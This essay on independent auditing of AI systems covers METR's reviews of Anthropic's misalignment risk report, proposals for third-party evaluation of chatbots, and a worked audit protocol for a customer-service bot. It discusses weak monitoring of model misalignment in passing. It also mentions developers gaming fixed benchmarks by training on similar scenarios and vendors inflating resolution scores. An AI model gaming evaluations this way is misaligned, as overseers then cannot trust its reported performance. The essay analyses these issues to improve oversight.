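Anthropic concluded in an August 2026 risk report that its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that claim for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to do such harm, but they considered the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

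The reviewers had read the internal version of the report, which contained examples that Anthropic left out of the public one. Those examples made them think Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even a careful reader of only the public version could have come away with too much confidence in the monitoring.

The terms of the review were weaker than those in Gujarat. The reviewers relied entirely on Anthropic's report, and Anthropic could redact any part of their text or veto publication. It did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions during the publication process, which is to Anthropic's credit. But it is hard to judge a system with a veto from one published review, because the public might never hear about a review that a company blocked.

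Five days before the review appeared, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced better terms for later work. METR staff would get access similar to employees', and METR would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic also set out conditions for independence, including that evaluators should neither hold equity in the company they evaluate nor depend on it financially.

In November, METR followed with a longer assessment, this time of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Its team, equal to about two and a half full-time people, spent eleven weeks at the company and held about fifteen interviews. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment but used free tokens from Anthropic, mostly to analyze data.

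In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping rival developers. METR had kept the right to reveal that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them. It used that right to publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

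So the evaluator saw much more than the October reviewers had, but readers had to take more on trust. This may be acceptable when the secrets are about how to train a powerful model. A company that runs a support bot has a much weaker case for secrecy, since a competitor would learn very little from the share of refunds that arrived. Any outside evaluator could also ask for the right to disclose redactions, which would hardly burden an honest deployer.

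### Who would measure, and who would pay

Most current proposals for third-party measurement concern social media or chatbots that people confide in. The table compares them on the points that mattered in Gujarat.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the measure | Who pays | Who holds the data | After a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU platform audits (in force) | Law and auditor | The platform | The platform, with access for the auditor | The platform must respond, and the EU can fine it for breaking the law |
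| EU researcher access (in force) | Researchers | Their funders | The platform, with access for approved researchers | Researchers publish |
| Evaluator for mental-health chatbots (proposed) | The evaluator, with clinicians | Not settled | The evaluator, from its own tests | Not settled |
| Crash-test-style ratings of AI companions (voluntary) | The rating body | The rating body's funders | The rating body | A poor public rating |
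| HumaneBench (voluntary) | The benchmark's makers | The benchmark's makers | The benchmark's makers | A low public score |
| Shared psychosocial evaluations (proposed) | A network of researchers | Not settled | Ideally a shared, anonymized collection | Public and political pressure |
| California's companion chatbot law (in force) | The state | The deployer | The deployer | No automatic penalty for a bad number, though users can sue over violations of the law |

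The strongest legal powers are in the EU's Digital Services Act, which places extra duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Each must pay for a yearly independent audit. The law forbids fees that depend on the result and limits how long an audit firm can serve the same platform. However, the platform still picks the firm, and Gujarat's old system also limited how long an auditor could stay. The auditors mainly check whether a platform has met its legal duties, such as assessing risks to users' mental wellbeing, so a platform can pass by assessing those risks properly even if its users are no better off.

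The act's rules on research are more promising for measuring welfare. Since October 2025, approved researchers have been able to request internal data through a national regulator to study risks to society, including to wellbeing. A team could ask for the share of teenagers who saw rule-breaking content in a given week, which Meta could calculate but doesn't publish. Researchers must be independent of commercial interests and make their results freely available. A platform can object that a request would endanger security or trade secrets, but it must propose another way of providing the data.

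The European Commission enforced these rights in December 2025, when it fined X €120 million for several breaches of the act, including obstructing researchers' access to public data. But the extra duties cover only very large platforms and search engines, so they don't apply to a hotel chain's support bot.

Privacy is the most serious objection to giving outsiders this data, and more so for chatbots than for feeds. Removing the user's name from a conversation does not make it anonymous if she has described her job, her town and her marriage. Anthropic's 2026 trial with outside teams avoided the problem by showing the teams only summaries, which they couldn't check. Asking users for permission is more respectful, though those who refuse may have had different experiences from those who agree.

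Researchers can also get conversations from users without involving the company. Stanford's *Regulating AI Chatbots Used for Therapy and Emotional Support* draws partly on chat logs from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. Those logs help researchers see how a delusion develops over weeks, but not how common the problem is, because all 19 people had already reported harm.

### Chatbots that people use for support

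The most detailed proposal for an outside evaluator comes from researchers at Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and the University of Texas at Austin, in a comment to the US Food and Drug Administration that Stanford HAI (2025) published. They cited a survey in which 24 percent of 2,000 American adults had used language models for mental health purposes. They knew of no public or nonprofit institution that tested chatbots for this use, and they wanted the government to designate one.

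The proposal is modeled on a testing program at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government agency. Companies that make face recognition software submit it to the agency, which runs the same tests on every product and measures accuracy and demographic bias. They don't choose the tests or grade the results, which avoids most of the conflict of interest in the old Gujarat system.

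A chatbot is harder to submit for testing than face recognition software because it keeps changing. Most researchers test chatbots through an *API*, a connection that lets their software send prompts to a model. But the public uses an app that adds instructions, remembers past conversations and may offer a choice of personalities. A company could do well on the API test while its app behaves differently, without anyone cheating. The researchers therefore want companies to give evaluators a connection to the version that users get.

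Existing mental health benchmarks cover only some symptoms, and nobody knows how well simulated patients represent real ones. A benchmark can test whether a chatbot responds to a suicidal message as clinicians would want, but not whether anybody recovers. An official evaluator starting now would be independent, but the tests available to it would be rather poor.

The same weakness affects proposals to rate AI companions as car safety programs rate cars. These proposals are attractive because a rating body can test publicly available products without the manufacturer's permission and give parents a simple answer. Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that reviews media for families, already publishes risk ratings of AI companions, and in 2025 it advised that nobody under 18 should use them. Testers can pose as teenagers and record whether a companion discusses self-harm or discourages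 them from seeing friends.

But engineers can compare what happens to a crash-test dummy with injuries in real accidents, so they know roughly what force on the dummy means for a person's ribs. Nobody can similarly predict a teenager's loneliness a year later from an AI companion's replies. A rating that deducted points for warmth would have given the chatbots in Kirk and colleagues' month-long trial clearly different scores, though their users' emotional health barely differed. But a rating body need not wait for a long trial before failing a companion that encourages self-harm.

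HumaneBench, which Building Humane Technology released in November 2025, is even cheaper. It gives popular models about 800 scenarios and has other AI models judge whether the answers respect the user's wellbeing. Anybody can compare the results across companies, which no deployer's internal score allows. However, its judges may share the biases of other LLM judges, and it tests single models under set conditions instead of following people. Developers can also game any fixed test by training on similar scenarios, which will raise their score whether or not their chatbot behaves better in the conversations that the test leaves out.

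The Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit that campaigned on the harms of social media, thinks the underlying problem is that each research team defines dependency or sycophancy in its own way, writes its own scoring rules and can't easily compare its results with other teams' results. The center wants a field of *psychosocial evaluations*, tests of how AI affects people's minds and relationships, with common tools and shared access to conversations. It is assembling a steering group and building a prototype to find the practical difficulties.

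This is slower than designating an official evaluator, but it addresses a problem that independence can't fix. The center points out that researchers tend to measure what a chatbot does, because they can observe it, and treat that as a sign of what happens to the user. Many tests also use only one prompt and one reply, although emotional dependency may take hundreds of messages to develop. Following people over months costs far more. A sensible compromise would be to run a few long studies and use them to find out which cheaper tests predict how people fare.

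### State laws and the case for waiting

American states have started to regulate companion chatbots, but mostly by requiring companies to report on themselves. California's SB 243, which took effect in January 2026, requires operators to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. Starting in July 2027, operators must also send the state's Office of Suicide Prevention a yearly report that includes how often they referred users to crisis services. An earlier version required regular third-party audits, but legislators removed that requirement before passing the bill.

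A count of referrals is ambiguous. If one company reports 50,000 and another reports 5,000, the first may have more users overall, more users in crisis, a more sensitive detector, or a chatbot that gives a hotline number to everyone who mentions a bad day. In its comment, Stanford HAI calls the law a step in the right direction but asks for the reports to be more standardized, to explain how each company detects a crisis, and to be open to academic researchers. An outside check of a sample of conversations would help even more, because it could also find people the detector missed.

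The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that generally favors light technology regulation, opposes hasty rules for chatbots. The available tests are weak, which gives this position some support. If a state made one benchmark the legal standard, companies would optimize for it and legislators might take years to replace it. A small developer would pay for the same test as OpenAI, and a chatbot that helps lonely people might disappear because it scored badly on an unvalidated scale.

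But these objections apply mainly to setting a passing score. A law can require companies to give access to data, report honestly and publish the results, while leaving researchers free to improve the measure. Waiting would slow that improvement, because nobody can validate a test of how chatbots affect people without data on those people, and the companies hold most of it. The EU's rules on researcher access are closer to this approach than California's reporting duty.

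None of these arrangements covers ordinary customer service, where measurement is easiest. Outcomes such as whether a refund arrived are clear, and the company usually knows how to reach the customer.

### A protocol for one customer-service bot

Suppose, with invented figures, that a hotel chain's support bot handles 40,000 conversations a month and its dashboard shows 78 percent of them as resolved. The chain pays the vendor $0.99 for each resolution. It wants an independent estimate of the resolution rate for one month, and the design below borrows heavily from the one used in Gujarat.

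1. **Assign the auditor.** The chain pays a fixed fee in advance to an industry fund or consumer organization, which chooses an auditor at random from a list of qualified firms.
2. **Publish the plan.** Before the month begins, the auditor publishes its definitions, its sampling method and the date on which the results will appear. The bot has solved a case if, two weeks later, the customer has what she asked for or a correct answer, without having needed a person or another channel. A correct explanation of why she can't have a refund also counts.
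3. **Get the full list.** Each week, the chain supplies a list of all conversations, including those that customers abandoned or that the bot handed to staff.
4. **Draw the sample.** The auditor picks conversations at random from each week's list. The chain and the vendor can't give those customers special treatment during the chat, because nobody knows yet which ones the auditor will pick.
5. **Check what happened.** Two weeks after each conversation, the auditor looks at bookings, refunds and later contacts, then asks the customer whether the problem is solved and whether she had to go elsewhere.
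6. **Repeat some of the work.** A second firm rechecks a random 20 percent of cases without seeing the first firm's verdicts. Part of the auditor's pay depends on how well the two agree.
7. **Publish on the announced date.** The chain gets a week to point out factual errors but has no veto. If it withdraws, the auditor publishes that fact.

The auditor can test whether the list is complete by posing as different kinds of customers in 60 conversations with the bot. If the chain leaves out a random 5 percent of conversations, there is about a 95 percent chance that at least one of the 60 will be missing from the list. In some of them, the auditor should pose as an angry customer, in case the chain leaves out only complaints.

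The standard formula for the sample size is:

n = z² × p × (1 − p) ÷ m²

Here m is the margin of error, p is the share of cases the bot solved, and z is 1.96 for 95 percent confidence. The auditor doesn't know p in advance, so it uses 0.5, which gives the largest sample. For a margin of 3 points, n = 1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 0.03² = 1,067.1, so the auditor needs 1,068 conversations. The company's total number of conversations hardly affects the sample size. Correcting for the chain's 40,000 reduces the sample only to 1,040, and a company with four million would still need about 1,068.

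The formula assumes that the auditor learns the outcome of every case, but some questions leave no trace in the records and some customers won't reply. The auditor therefore samples 1,400 conversations and phones a random 100 of the customers who don't reply.

| Customers in the sample | Number | Solved by the bot |
|---|---|---|
| Company records settle the case | 900 | 585 |
| Records don't settle it, but the customer replies | 250 | 190 |
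| Records don't settle it, and the customer stays silent | 250 | 125 (estimated) |
| All | 1,400 | 900, or 64% |

The auditor uses the phone calls to estimate the result for silent customers. It reaches 80 of the 100 and finds that the bot solved the problem for 40, so it assumes the bot did so for half of all 250. Because the auditor phoned only some of the silent customers, the margin of error is larger than for a simple sample of 1,400, but it is still 3.0 points. If the auditor had ignored the silent customers, its estimate would have been 67 percent.

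The 20 people whom nobody could reach might differ from the other 80. The overall rate would be 62.5 percent if the bot failed all of them and 66.1 percent if it helped all of them. The auditor should publish that range next to the margin of error. Either way, the dashboard's 78 percent is far too high. Over the month, it overstates the number of customers the bot helped by about 5,500.

The sample is too small for some other questions. If 140 of the 1,400 customers wrote in Spanish, the margin for that group would be about 8 points even with every outcome known. The difference between this year's rate and next year's would have a margin of about 4.2 points, so a change from 64 to 67 percent could easily be chance. Two weeks is also too short to catch a few billing problems, which appear only on the next card statement. The auditor could recheck those cases later and publish a correction.

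The cost is reasonable for a company of this size. At 20 minutes per case, the 1,400 checks and 280 rechecks take 560 hours, or $22,400 at $40 an hour. If the month is typical, roughly $65,000 of the vendor's annual bill of about $370,000 would be for customers the bot didn't help. A hotel with 500 conversations a month could accept a margin of error of 10 points, which requires only 97 known outcomes.

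Customers should know before they start typing that an independent auditor may check their case. The chat window can display this notice and let them opt out, and the auditor can report how many did. For most refunds and bookings, the auditor needs only the request and the relevant account records, so the chain can remove card numbers and unrelated messages before sharing the case.

The vendor could still try to improve its score without improving its bot, for example by steering difficult customers to the phone before a conversation begins. The auditor can watch for this by publishing the number and type of conversations each year, along with the number of calls. Other ways of raising the score are harmless, such as making sure that customers get their refunds within two weeks.

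The chain can avoid repeating the whole exercise every month by running its LLM judge on the same 1,400 conversations and comparing the judge's verdicts with the audited outcomes. This shows how often the judge passes a conversation that failed or fails one that succeeded. The chain can then correct the judge's results for those errors and use them until the next audit. The correction will go out of date if the vendor changes the bot, the judge or the kinds of cases the bot handles, so the contract should require the vendor to announce such changes and the chain to check a new sample after each one.
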